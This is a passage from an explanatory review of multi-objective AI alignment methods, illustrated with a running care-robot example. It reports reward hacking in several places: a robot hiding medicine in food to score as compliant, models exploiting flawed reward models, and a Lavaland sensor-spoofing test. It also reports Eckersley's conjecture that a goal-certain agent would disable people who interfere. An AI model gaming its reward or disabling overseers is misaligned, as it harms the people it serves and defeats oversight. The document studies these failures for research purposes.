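People can also give their preferences while the agent is still learning, by answering questions instead of choosing among trained policies. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) developed an early method for this, called MORAL. It first learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then assumes that all weightings of those rewards are equally likely. The agent trains on the average of the possible weightings, shows an expert two runs and asks which is better. Each answer updates the probabilities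 of the weightings through the Bradley–Terry formula described above, and training continues with the new average. To save the expert's time, MORAL looks for pairs of runs whose comparison would rule out as many weightings as possible, whichever way the expert answers.

In one test, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people on a small grid and could also spend time fighting a fire. The run that saved more people was always preferred, with time spent on the fire as a tie-breaker. This is a priority order, so the test also shows that learned weights can imitate one when the options are limited. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.1 steps on the fire. An agent that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only 12.3 steps on the fire.

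The comparison somewhat favours MORAL, since its agent also had a ready-made reward for fighting the fire and 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. More importantly for this reply, a program, not people, gave all the answers in the test by a fixed rule. Peschl and colleagues expected real people to be less consistent, so they repeated a second test with some of the answers replaced by random ones. Replacing 10% sharply increased the mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the preferences it was meant to learn. Still, well-chosen questions with 30% random answers did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers.

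MORAL can only learn weighted sums, so it could not learn the preferences of an owner who wants a4. If she prefers a4 to both a1 and a2, no weight fits her answers. MORAL allows for mistaken answers, so it would treat at least one of hers as an error, even though they are consistent, and settle on some weight anyway. The robot would then end up with a1 or a2.

A more flexible model of her preferences could avoid this. Hayes and colleagues describe work by Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), who also asked for comparisons but fitted a curve that can take almost any shape, as long as getting more of an objective never makes an outcome worse. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues report in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (2021) that this approach successfully modelled traffic regulation experts' preferences across 11 objectives. Because people gave those answers, the traffic study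 is better evidence than MORAL that comparisons can work in practice.

Peschl and colleagues also tested what happens when the person answering has bad intentions. They trained an agent on demonstrations from two experts who both avoided breaking vases. When asked to compare runs, they always chose the one with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no weighting of the two rewards favoured breaking them. They caution that this protection only works if every learned reward leads to safe behaviour. It would also prevent a well-meaning person from correcting a mistake that both rewards share.

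### Stated weights depend on how the question is put

When a model takes weights from its users, they still have to say how much each objective matters. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people give an objective more total weight when its parts are listed separately. If the care robot's designers split compliance into medicine, diet and exercise, an owner who weights everything equally would put 3/4 of the weight on compliance instead of 1/2. If the robot scores the same on all three parts, its choice changes from a2 to a1, even though her opinion of the patient's treatment has not changed. Designers sometimes have good reasons to split an objective, as with the traffic controller whose pollution score hid the high levels around a school, but doing so could unintentionally raise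 the total weight on pollution.

The weight on an objective should also depend on how much the options differ on it. Someone choosing between two flats should give rent little weight if the rents differ by only five euros, however important rent is in general. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights too little when the range of outcomes changes.

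*ParetoChat* (2026) uses a language model to help people choose among options through conversation. In its worked example, the user wants a low cost and a short delivery time, and the program rescales both so that the worst available value counts as 1 and the best as 0. Five of the options range from €15,000 to €101,000 in cost and from 30 to 35 minutes in delivery time. If the user says that cost and time matter equally, and the program applies equal weights to these five options, one minute counts as much as €17,200. Without the two options that cost about €100,000, the remaining costs differ by €10,000 and the times by one minute, so with the same weights a minute counts as much as €10,000. A user who saw the options themselves could decide whether a minute was worth either amount.

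Participants in both older studies gave weights, so the results are evidence against methods that need weights, including language models with a slider for each objective. They are weaker evidence against the original reply, in which people choose among outcomes. The way a table presents its options could still influence people, but we can't estimate how much from errors in stated weights.

### Long menus and unreliable scores

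The number of possible tradeoffs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If designers set each weight in steps of 0.1 and the weights must add up to 1, they have this many combinations to cover:

| Objectives | Combinations of weights |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 10 | 92,378 |

Many combinations lead to the same policy, so there are usually fewer policies to choose from than combinations. But Vamplew and colleagues write that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most research uses two to four. A system based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, they note, would need ten objectives. Merging reduces training to ten runs, but somebody still has to find a good model among thousands of possible merges.

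Software can help people search through the policies. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, survey methods for plotting policies, finding patterns in them and exploring how uncertain their scores are. Asking people to compare policies also shortens the search, but the rule fitted to their answers may be the wrong kind.

A long menu also makes it more likely that the policy with the best measurement got it partly by luck. Suppose 20 policies are equally good, and each one's measured autonomy has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 measurements will overstate the true value by about 0.09 on average. A menu that leaves out every policy with worse measurements will tend to keep the overrated ones. Designers can correct for this by measuring the shortlisted policies again on new runs.

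New runs don't help when the score measures the wrong thing, as with the robot that hides medicine in food. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit flaws in their rewards. *One Model for All* has the same weakness in its evaluation because it ranks answers with reward models, and it concedes that human judgements would be stronger evidence.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the difference between the true reward and one learned from people's comparisons can grow without limit, even if the learned reward fits its training objective perfectly. It also proves that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so halving it takes four times as many models. But if every model counts empty pill cups as compliance, combining them would not reveal the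 hidden medicine.

Watching the robot might, and it could also reveal an objective missing from the table. If nobody thought to score privacy, a robot that films the patient all day looks no worse in the table than one that doesn't.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) compared short videos of an agent's actions with summaries written by a language model in a user study. Of the 192 participants in the final analysis, 75.5% preferred the written summaries. Some explained that they had to interpret the videos themselves, whereas the text already gave an interpretation. The participants were judging the summaries rather than choosing a policy to use, and people may prefer a summary that leaves out something important. An owner who reads that the robot "ensures the patient takes all medication" learns less than one who watches it stir a pill into the soup. But an owner can't watch every run of every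 policy, so she would probably need written summaries to decide which videos to watch.

### Who chooses, and from which options

Engineers can easily hand the choice to someone else when one person bears the consequences, but the care robot affects a patient, a doctor and a family. Vamplew and colleagues set two conditions for such cases. The objectives must include everything that anyone affected considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect all their interests. They warn that a single rule written in advance may represent only the average preference and neglect minorities. Consulting people or having them vote on the learned policies avoids this, but it takes time and introduces the known problems of voting.

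One of those problems could arise with just three of the robot's actions:

- The doctor prefers a1 to a4 and a4 to a2.
- The daughter prefers a4 to a2 and a2 to a1.
- The patient prefers a2 to a1 and a1 to a4, because he wants either his freedom or a treatment that works, and not something in between.

By two votes to one, a1 beats a4, a4 beats a2, and a2 beats a1. If the three vote first between a1 and a4, and then between the winner and a2, a2 wins. Starting with a4 and a2 leads to a1, and starting with a1 and a2 leads to a4. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, even though everybody can see the same scores.

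Developers of language models often avoid a vote by giving each user a different model. This works for matters of taste, such as the length of a summary. For other matters, Rame and colleagues repeat a warning that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see, and suggest limiting how far users can adjust a model. Somebody has to set those limits, which would also apply to users who disagree with them.

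The people who prepare the options also influence the result, often through decisions that look technical. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) plots policies by their benefit to an organisation and their fairness to the people it makes decisions about. It measures fairness in two ways, by the difference in benefit between groups and by the benefit of the worst-off group. Suppose one policy gives two groups 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.9. The first policy looks fairer by the difference between groups, but the second looks fairer by the benefit of the worst-off group. Showing voters only one of these measures would therefore favour one policy.

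A user talking with *ParetoChat* doesn't know the full list of options and sees only those that the program's current combination rule selects. If that rule were always a weighted sum, an owner could talk to such a program for any length of time without being shown a4. *ParetoChat* keeps a record of the options it has shown, the ones the user rejected and the rules it used. An independent reviewer could compare that record with the full set of policies and identify those the user was never offered.

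## Choosing a policy that does well under many weightings

Offering a menu of policies only works if somebody is there to choose. A hospital robot may have to treat patients whose wishes nobody has asked about, and a company may want to release one language model for all its users. Here, designers who don't know the right weights can look for a single policy that is acceptable under all the weights they consider plausible. They then have to specify a range for the weights instead of exact values.

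### Worst-case value and regret

Let W be the set of plausible weights. The *worst-case value* of a policy π is its lowest weighted sum over that set:

min over w in W of w·V(π).

The *regret* of π at a given weight is the gap between its score and the best score available at that weight. Its largest regret is

max over w in W of [best available score at w − w·V(π)].

A cautious designer can pick the policy with the highest worst-case value or the one with the lowest worst-case regret. The second rule, *minimax regret*, is common in decision-support research, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026).

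For the care robot, let w again be the weight on compliance. Each action's score is linear in w, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. Its largest regret is also at an end, because the best available score is convex in w.

| Action | Worst-case value, w from 0.4 to 0.6 | Worst-case value, w from 0.5 to 0.9 | Worst-case value, w from 0.8 to 0.95 | Largest regret, w from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
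| a1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| a3 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.250 |
| a4 | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.670 | 0.200 |
| a5 | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.603 | 0.295 |
| a2 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.350 |

For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, a2 has the highest worst-case value and is also the best action at every weight in the range. The same is true of a1 from 0.8 to 0.95. In both ranges, the designer gets the right action without having to know the exact weight.

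The range from 0.5 to 0.9 is harder because it contains 2/3, where the best action changes. Maximizing the worst-case value gives a5, which scores between 0.605 and 0.625 across this range. But if w is 0.9, a5 scores 0.295 less than a1. Minimax regret gives a4, which never scores more than 0.20 below the best action for a given weight in the range. Neither a4 nor a5 is the best action at any single weight.

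### The range and the rule as a specification

A range is easier to get right than a single weight, since 0.5 to 0.9 covers an owner at 0.55 as well as one at 0.85. But a wider range gives a weaker guarantee. If W contains every weight from 0 to 1, the smallest achievable regret doubles to 0.40. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the owner's weight, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, an owner with a w of 0.3 is outside the range of 0.5 to 0.9 and would lose 0.38 if a4 were chosen.

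The ends of the range also affect the choice. With a lower end of 0.5, choosing by worst-case value gives a2 if the upper end is below 0.778 and a5 if it is above. Deciding whether 0.8 is a plausible weight therefore affects how the robot treats the patient. The choice between a4 and a5 depends on whether the owner worries more about a low score or a missed opportunity, which studying her weights won't reveal.

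If all weights from 0.5 to 0.9 are equally likely, the cautious choice, a4, falls short of the best action by 0.12 on average, while a1 falls short by 0.05. An owner who can tolerate an occasional large loss should prefer a1.

If the robot could randomise, the range would imply a single weight. Choosing a1 one third of the time and a2 otherwise gives average values of (0.667, 0.667), so the mixture scores 0.667 under every weight and beats a5 on worst-case value. It is also one of the best policies at w = 2/3, the weight at which the best available score is lowest. The designer gave a range, but she gets a policy suited to a weight of 2/3, and nobody chose that weight to match the patient's interests.

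Refusing to restrict the weights doesn't avoid the problem either. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, and putting all the weight on that number makes them equal. Over all possible weights, therefore,

min over w of w·V(π) = min(V₁(π), …, V_d(π)).

Maximising worst-case value over all weights is the same as *maximin*, choosing the policy whose worst score is highest. A designer who claims to assume nothing about the weights has adopted this rule, and the policy it selects depends on the units of each objective. Minimax regret over all weights is the same as the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, which ranks policies by their largest shortfall from the best available score on any objective. Both rules pick a5 for the care robot.

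### A written reward as evidence

Designers who have already written a reward can use it to work out which other rewards are plausible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. A designer usually has certain situations in mind and writes a reward that produces good behaviour in them. Her reward is therefore strong evidence of what she wants in those situations but weak evidence of what she wants elsewhere.

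The paper assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps a robot spends on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour they produce in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β w·φ̃).

She is therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standards. The number β expresses how reliable she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w after the robot has seen w̃:

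P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards the designer might have written. Without Z(w), weights that give a high reward to every kind of behaviour would look more plausible than they should.

Suppose an engineer considers compliance weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the care robot, and tests it where it can only perform a1 or a2. She writes 0.9, and the robot performs a1. A weight of 0.7 would also have produced a1, so her test couldn't distinguish the two. If β = 10, the three weights were equally likely beforehand, and the robot always takes the best action for the written weight, the probabilities become 7% for 0.5, 41% for 0.7 and 52% for 0.9.

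Suppose the robot can also perform an action worth (0.90, 0.40). A robot that takes the written 0.9 literally still picks a1. A robot that compares actions by their lowest score across all three weights picks the new action, which has a lowest score of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for a1 and 0.55 for a2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose cautious planning because maximising the expected reward would ignore most of the uncertainty. Averaging over the possible weights gives the same plan as using their mean, which is 0.79 in this example. Their robot instead draws a sample of plausible weights and looks for the route with the highest reward under the worst weights in the sample. Letting the worst weights differ at each step, rather than fixing them for the whole route, is more cautious and worked considerably better. A limited sample is more likely to contain some set of weights that penalises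 each dangerous terrain separately than a single set that penalises them all.

### The Lavaland experiment

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. A simulated designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava, which the designer had not considered. The experiment measured how often the robot entered the lava.

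In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. The training maps contained no lava, so any weight on that feature would have produced the same behaviour there. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through lava. The cautious robot took into account that the true reward might penalise lava heavily, so it went around.

Another version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but in the test, lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A literal robot that relied on the wrong sensor could head for the lava. The cautious robot treated both sensors as equally plausible guides to the true reward and went to a target that both identified.

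The hardest version had no lava feature. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. When the written reward was a linear function of these numbers, the cautious robot did about as well as in the simpler tests. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could label cells only as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because it reasoned from behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers.

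These results show that a robot can avoid some mistakes its designer never thought of. But the designer was simulated, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may make systematic errors that their model leaves out. The robot also needs to know where the reward was designed to work and which rewards the designer could have chosen. The follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still takes the designer's possible choices as known. Caution can also make the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava.

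### Why cautious planning needs a reference point

Subtracting the same amounts from every action's scores doesn't affect the choice under fixed weights, because the differences between actions stay the same, but it can change the choice in worst-case planning. For example, if the weight ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and the designer subtracts a1's values, (1, 0), from every action's, then a1 scores 0 at every weight and each of the others scores below 0 at some weight in the range. Worst-case planning therefore picks a1 instead of a5. If the designer subtracts a2's values instead, it picks a2.

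This happens because the worst weight can differ between actions. The subtraction lowers all the scores equally at any one weight, but the rule compares scores at different weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a common reference point, which the designer must also specify. They tried the robot's starting state, the average features seen in training and a measure of how well other routes would do. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

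Regret avoids this difficulty because it compares actions at the same weight, so the subtraction cancels out. But regret depends on which actions are available. Removing a2 changes the minimax regret choice over the same range from a4 to a tie between a1 and a3. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another. Its method therefore estimates each stakeholder's weights, which remain useful when the possible policies change.

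### Errors that no range of weights can cover

If a robot that films the patient all day scores the same on every objective as one that doesn't, no weighting will distinguish them. If filming helps the robot raise its scores even slightly, optimisation will favour filming, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on missing objectives.

Flawed objectives cause a similar problem. The robot's policy of hiding medicine in food has the highest possible worst-case value and no regret, so both cautious rules select it.

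The hardest Lavaland test is only a partial exception. The robot had no feature labelled lava, but the 50 numbers it observed still differed between lava and other terrain. A care robot could be similarly cautious about filming only if something in its data changed when it filmed.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against an adversary that repeatedly picks the reward weights under which the policy scores worst. In a pandemic simulation, the adversary varies the weights on three features, labelled infection summary, early stage and smoothness. None of them directly measures political cost, the objective missing from the pandemic reward that Pan and colleagues tested. An adversary limited to these features could penalize a policy for its political cost only if that cost also showed up in one of them.

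### Robust training and decoding for language models

Developers can use worst-case value to choose text while a language model is writing. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) have the model draft 16 continuations of 16 tokens each. For each draft, a trained predictor estimates how the finished answer would score on each objective. An algorithm then looks for the weights that make the predicted weighted score lowest, picks the draft that scores highest under those weights, and repeats this for the next 16 tokens.

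They used GPT-4o to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted a win when the lower of an answer's two scores beat the lower of the original model's two scores. Their method won 59.1% of the time. The same procedure with equal weights won 57.6%, and a model trained on an equal sum of the rewards won 54.6%. If the judge scored all 1,024 test prompts, chance could easily move each figure by 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence that worst-case weights beat equal ones. The advantage was clearer when reward models did the scoring, but the method also uses reward scores to choose its answers. With up to ten objectives, it stayed ahead of equal weights, though both got worse as objectives were added.

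Son and colleagues' method has a setting, λ, that controls how strongly the model pursues the rewards instead of staying close to its original behaviour. When λ is low, the method behaves much like equal weighting, and when λ is high, it puts nearly all the weight on the objective with the lowest score. A developer who adjusts λ is therefore still adjusting the tradeoff between objectives, although Son and colleagues present the method as needing no information about their relative importance.

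*Which Preferences to Train On?* also uses a worst case, but to choose which weights to train on. The user gives the model weights, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness. During training, an adversary shifts training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. In the paper's experiments, training mainly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but led to a much narrower choice of tradeoffs between humour and helpfulness. The adversarial method gave the best Pareto front on most tasks and took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative.

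Users of this model still choose the tradeoff, so the adversary only affects how well the model carries out their choice. The adversary selects weights where the model's score is low, rather than weights where its regret is high. For the care robot, it would concentrate on weights near 2/3 even after the robot had learned the best actions there, because no action scores above 0.667 at that weight. Real training could waste effort in the same way.

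*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to the preferences themselves. Its method starts from estimates of how often people prefer one answer to another, allows for limited error in them, and optimises for the worst case within that limit. Under certain conditions, it guarantees a minimum win rate for every set of preferences within the limit. But someone has to set the limit, and people whose preferences lie outside it get no guarantee.

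### Small portfolios with guarantees

A single robust policy may suit nobody very well. For the care robot, a5 reaches at least 60% of the best available score whatever the weight, and no other single action guarantees more. Choosing whichever of a1 and a2 scores higher for a given weight guarantees 100%. Designers can therefore look for a small *portfolio* of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting.

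Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, describe an algorithm that builds such portfolios for language models. For every w, at least one policy π in the portfolio must satisfy

score of π at w ≥ (1 − ε) × best score at w − δ,

where ε and δ are the permitted errors. The algorithm spreads a grid over the possible weights. It trains a new model for a point on the grid only if it can't prove that an earlier model is good enough there, and at the end it removes models that the portfolio doesn't need.

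The paper proves that for d objectives, the portfolio contains at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies. Here μ and α set the precision, and smaller values mean smaller errors. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 557 policies for two objectives and about 232,000 for three, and ε can still be as high as 0.2. The proof thus promises little for models that are expensive to train, though actual portfolios can be far smaller than the limit. In experiments, they generally came closer to the best scores than portfolios of the same size built from random or evenly spaced weights.

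This guarantee covers only weighted sums, so an owner who wants a4 may not find it in the portfolio. In an earlier paper, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, allowed for uncertainty about the combination rule itself. They considered all rules of the form

((V₁^p + … + V_N^p) / N)^(1/p),

where each V is the value for one of N people or groups. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low values count for more, and in the limit only the lowest counts. The care robot's best action is a2 for the average and a5 for the lowest value, and these two cover every p in between. If designers could keep only a2, it would still reach at least 83% of the best value for any p.

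Small portfolios also did well in the paper's simulations. The table shows each portfolio's worst result across all p, as a share of the best value for that p.

| Simulation | One policy | Three policies |
|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 92% | 98% |
| Disaster relief | 71% | 94% |
| Taxi service | 66% | 97% |

In all three simulations, the algorithm picked from policies that had already been trained, which is easier than training new ones. Larger portfolios didn't always do better. With eight policies, the taxi portfolio reached only 87%, probably because of randomness in training.

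Using a portfolio also means that somebody must again choose which policy to follow. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies portfolios for agents that are uncertain about their environment, and treats minimax regret for a single policy as the special case of a one-member portfolio. It notes that its guarantee assumes the best member has been selected and doesn't account for what it takes to find that member. For the care robot, a portfolio of a1 and a2 guarantees the best score only if someone knows whether w is above 2/3.

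### Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives

So far, the designers have been unsure of weights that could in principle be right. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some high-stakes decisions there may be no satisfactory tradeoff to find. His examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. One of them uses four principles that many people find plausible:

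1. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making everyone in a population happier and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
3. If enough of the people in an unequal population are badly off, an equal population of the same size is at least as good, even if its welfare is only slightly above that of the worst off.
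4. If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the happier one is better.

The argument starts with the very happy population from the first principle. The second principle lets us make its members slightly happier and add a huge number of people with lives barely worth living, without making the outcome worse. The third implies that an equal population with very low welfare is at least as good as the result. The fourth implies that a slightly happier population, whose lives are still barely worth living, is better than that one. This last population is therefore better than the one we started with, which contradicts the first principle. No complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four principles.

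Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build a system that gives up one such principle while people still disagree about which to give up. He proposes leaving some comparisons open instead. At least two comparisons in the cycle must be open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a probability of at least 1/4 of being broken. With n principles in a cycle, this minimum is 1/n.

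The care robot could leave comparisons open in a similar way, by calling one action better than another only if it never scores lower under any plausible weight. For weights from 0.5 to 0.9, this rules out only a3, which never scores higher than a1. For each of the other nine pairs of actions, the order changes somewhere within the range. The robot must still choose among the four remaining actions.

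Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and asking a person, and he concedes that none is ideal. A system that assigns each action a probability of being best could take the most probable one if its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. The designer has to decide how large a lead is enough, but people still make the hardest decisions.

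He also conjectures, without proof, that uncertainty would make powerful AI systems safer. An agent that is certain of an open-ended goal has reason to disable anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain agent would leave others alone unless they threatened a wide range of goals. But a robot can allow for unknown weights without being uncertain in his sense. If it maximises worst-case value over weights from 0.5 to 0.9, it scores every policy with a single number, so it can rank them all and has no reason to ask which action the patient prefers.

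## Combining objectives by worst-case and loss-averse rules

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. A delivery robot with fixed weights would accept any number of injuries if it delivered enough parcels. To prevent such exchanges, designers can use a rule that gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst. They hope this rule will work tolerably well even if nobody knows the right tradeoff.

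### Taking the lowest score

The strictest rule of this kind is maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. It needs no weights, but it compares compliance scores directly with autonomy scores, so its choice can depend on the units used for each.

| Action | Compliance | Autonomy out of 1 | Lower score | Autonomy out of 10 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
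| a3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| a4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| a5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 6.5 | 0.60 |
| a2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 |

The care robot picks a5 when the designer scores autonomy out of 1 and a3 when she scores it out of 10, although nothing about the patient has changed. When autonomy is scored out of 10, compliance is the lower score for every action except a1, so the rule maximises compliance among the other four.

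The top of the autonomy scale therefore works like a weight. The robot picks a2 if the top score is below 0.77, a5 between 0.77 and 1.71, a4 between 1.71 and 7.5, and a3 above 7.5. A designer could choose the scale by asking which levels of compliance and autonomy are equally bad, but her answer would itself be a tradeoff between the two.

Maximin also ranks options only by their lowest score. Given a choice between compliance and autonomy scores of (0.60, 0.65) and (0.59, 1.00), it selects the first, which gains 0.01 of compliance and loses 0.35 of autonomy. It doesn't guarantee good training either, since Li and colleagues found that a language model trained on the lower of two rewards could still end up guessing.

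### Loss-averse sums

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose a softer rule. It passes each objective's value x through a curve and adds up the results. They call their main curve SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is 0 or below

Under this rule, each further gain in an objective counts for less and each further loss counts for more. If two objectives start at zero and one falls by 1, the other must rise by 4.6 to compensate. If the first falls by 2, the second must rise by 594, and if it falls by 3, by about 194 million. The rule doesn't strictly forbid any trade-off, but hardly any real gain would be enough to offset a large loss.

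They also tried three variants:

- **ELA** uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well as losses, so no gain can ever add more than 1. It ranks options exactly as Rolf's earlier rule, MORE, which uses −e^(−x).
- **LELA** uses x + 1 − e^(−x), so large gains keep counting almost in full.
- **SEBA** adds up performance scores unchanged and subtracts the square of each safety violation.

The scale of the scores determines how cautious these rules are. If the care robot's scores run from 0 to 1, a gain of only 0.11 offsets a loss of 0.1, so SFELLA behaves much like an ordinary sum. Smith and colleagues designed it for values mostly between −3 and 3, but acknowledge that the values in their tests varied much more widely.

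### Tests against a thresholded agent

They tested the rules in four small grid worlds from earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues. In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one when it carries two. Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box that blocks its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a longer route that it can reverse. In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut but should close the doors behind it.

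The agent received a primary reward for finishing quickly and an alignment reward for not disturbing its surroundings. The researchers evaluated it by a score hidden from the agent, which was the primary reward minus penalties for lasting damage, such as 50 for each bottle left on the floor. For comparison, they trained an agent with a threshold on the alignment reward. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for 100 more without learning, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. The table gives the average hidden scores.

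| Environment | SFELLA, during learning | Thresholded, during learning | Plain sum, during learning | SFELLA, after | Thresholded, after | Plain sum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

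SFELLA did better than the thresholded agent during learning in three of the four environments, which matters for agents that learn in the real world, where early mistakes do damage. Smith and colleagues suggest that SFELLA learned faster because its curve responds to every small change, while a threshold responds only at one level. To test this, they rounded the values before applying the curve. In Breakable Bottles, the score during learning fell to 4.08 when they rounded the alignment value to the nearest 1, and to 1.39 when they rounded it to the nearest 100.

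According to the paper's abstract, SFELLA matched the thresholded agent after learning, but in Sokoban it scored 4.36 against the thresholded agent's 40. If its failed runs all ended at −4, like those of the plain sum, only 19 of the 100 repetitions found the safe route. SFELLA's Sokoban result is clearly fragile, since its score during learning was 11.06 in an earlier workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, but −10.29 in the journal version.

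The researchers then multiplied one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. With the primary reward 100 times as large, SFELLA still reached 36 in Breakable Bottles and 43 in Doors after learning, while the plain sum reached 16 and 25. The logarithm shrinks large gains, so scaling them up makes little difference. However, SFELLA fell to 33 in Unbreakable Bottles and 3 in Sokoban, while the thresholded agent kept almost the same score in all four environments.

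Rescaling the alignment reward affected both agents. When it was cut to a tenth of its original size, SFELLA still solved Doors and the thresholded agent did not, but in Breakable Bottles SFELLA scored 16 and the thresholded agent scored 28. Multiplying the alignment reward by 10 raised SFELLA's score in Sokoban to a perfect 40. A designer who knew the right scale could therefore have avoided the failure, but finding that scale is much like finding a weight. Smith and colleagues describe SFELLA in their abstract as relatively robust to changes of scale, but they are more careful in their discussion, where they say the results went against their prediction that rescaling would show SFELLA at its best.

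They also compared SFELLA with MORE in a world where the agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink but could also collect gold. When each step on the gold tile was worth 1.6, SFELLA collected 413 more units of gold over the last 5,000 steps and ended with slightly less food and drink. MORE visited the gold tile less often once each step there was worth more than about 0.4. Both rules are loss-averse, but a designer who chooses between them is deciding how much food and drink the agent should give up for gold.

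### Rewards at each step and forecasts of the total

A designer can apply a curve to each reward as it arrives or to the agent's learned forecast of its total future reward. In both papers, the researchers applied the curve to the forecasts. As with other non-linear rules, the choice can change the result. The table shows SFELLA applied to three sequences of rewards on one objective, without discounting.

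| Rewards | Curve applied at each step | Curve applied to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 losses of 0.1 | −3.16 | −19.09 |
| One loss of 3 | −19.09 | −19.09 |
| A loss of 3, then a gain of 3 | −17.70 | 0.00 |

Suppose the robot takes away a little of the patient's freedom every day for a month. If the designer applies the curve at each step, the harm counts for about a sixth as much as it does if she applies the curve to the total. But if she applies it to the total, the robot can lock the patient in today and cancel the loss by giving him extra freedom later. The designer is therefore deciding a question about the patient's interests when she chooses where to apply the curve: whether later freedom makes up for being locked in.

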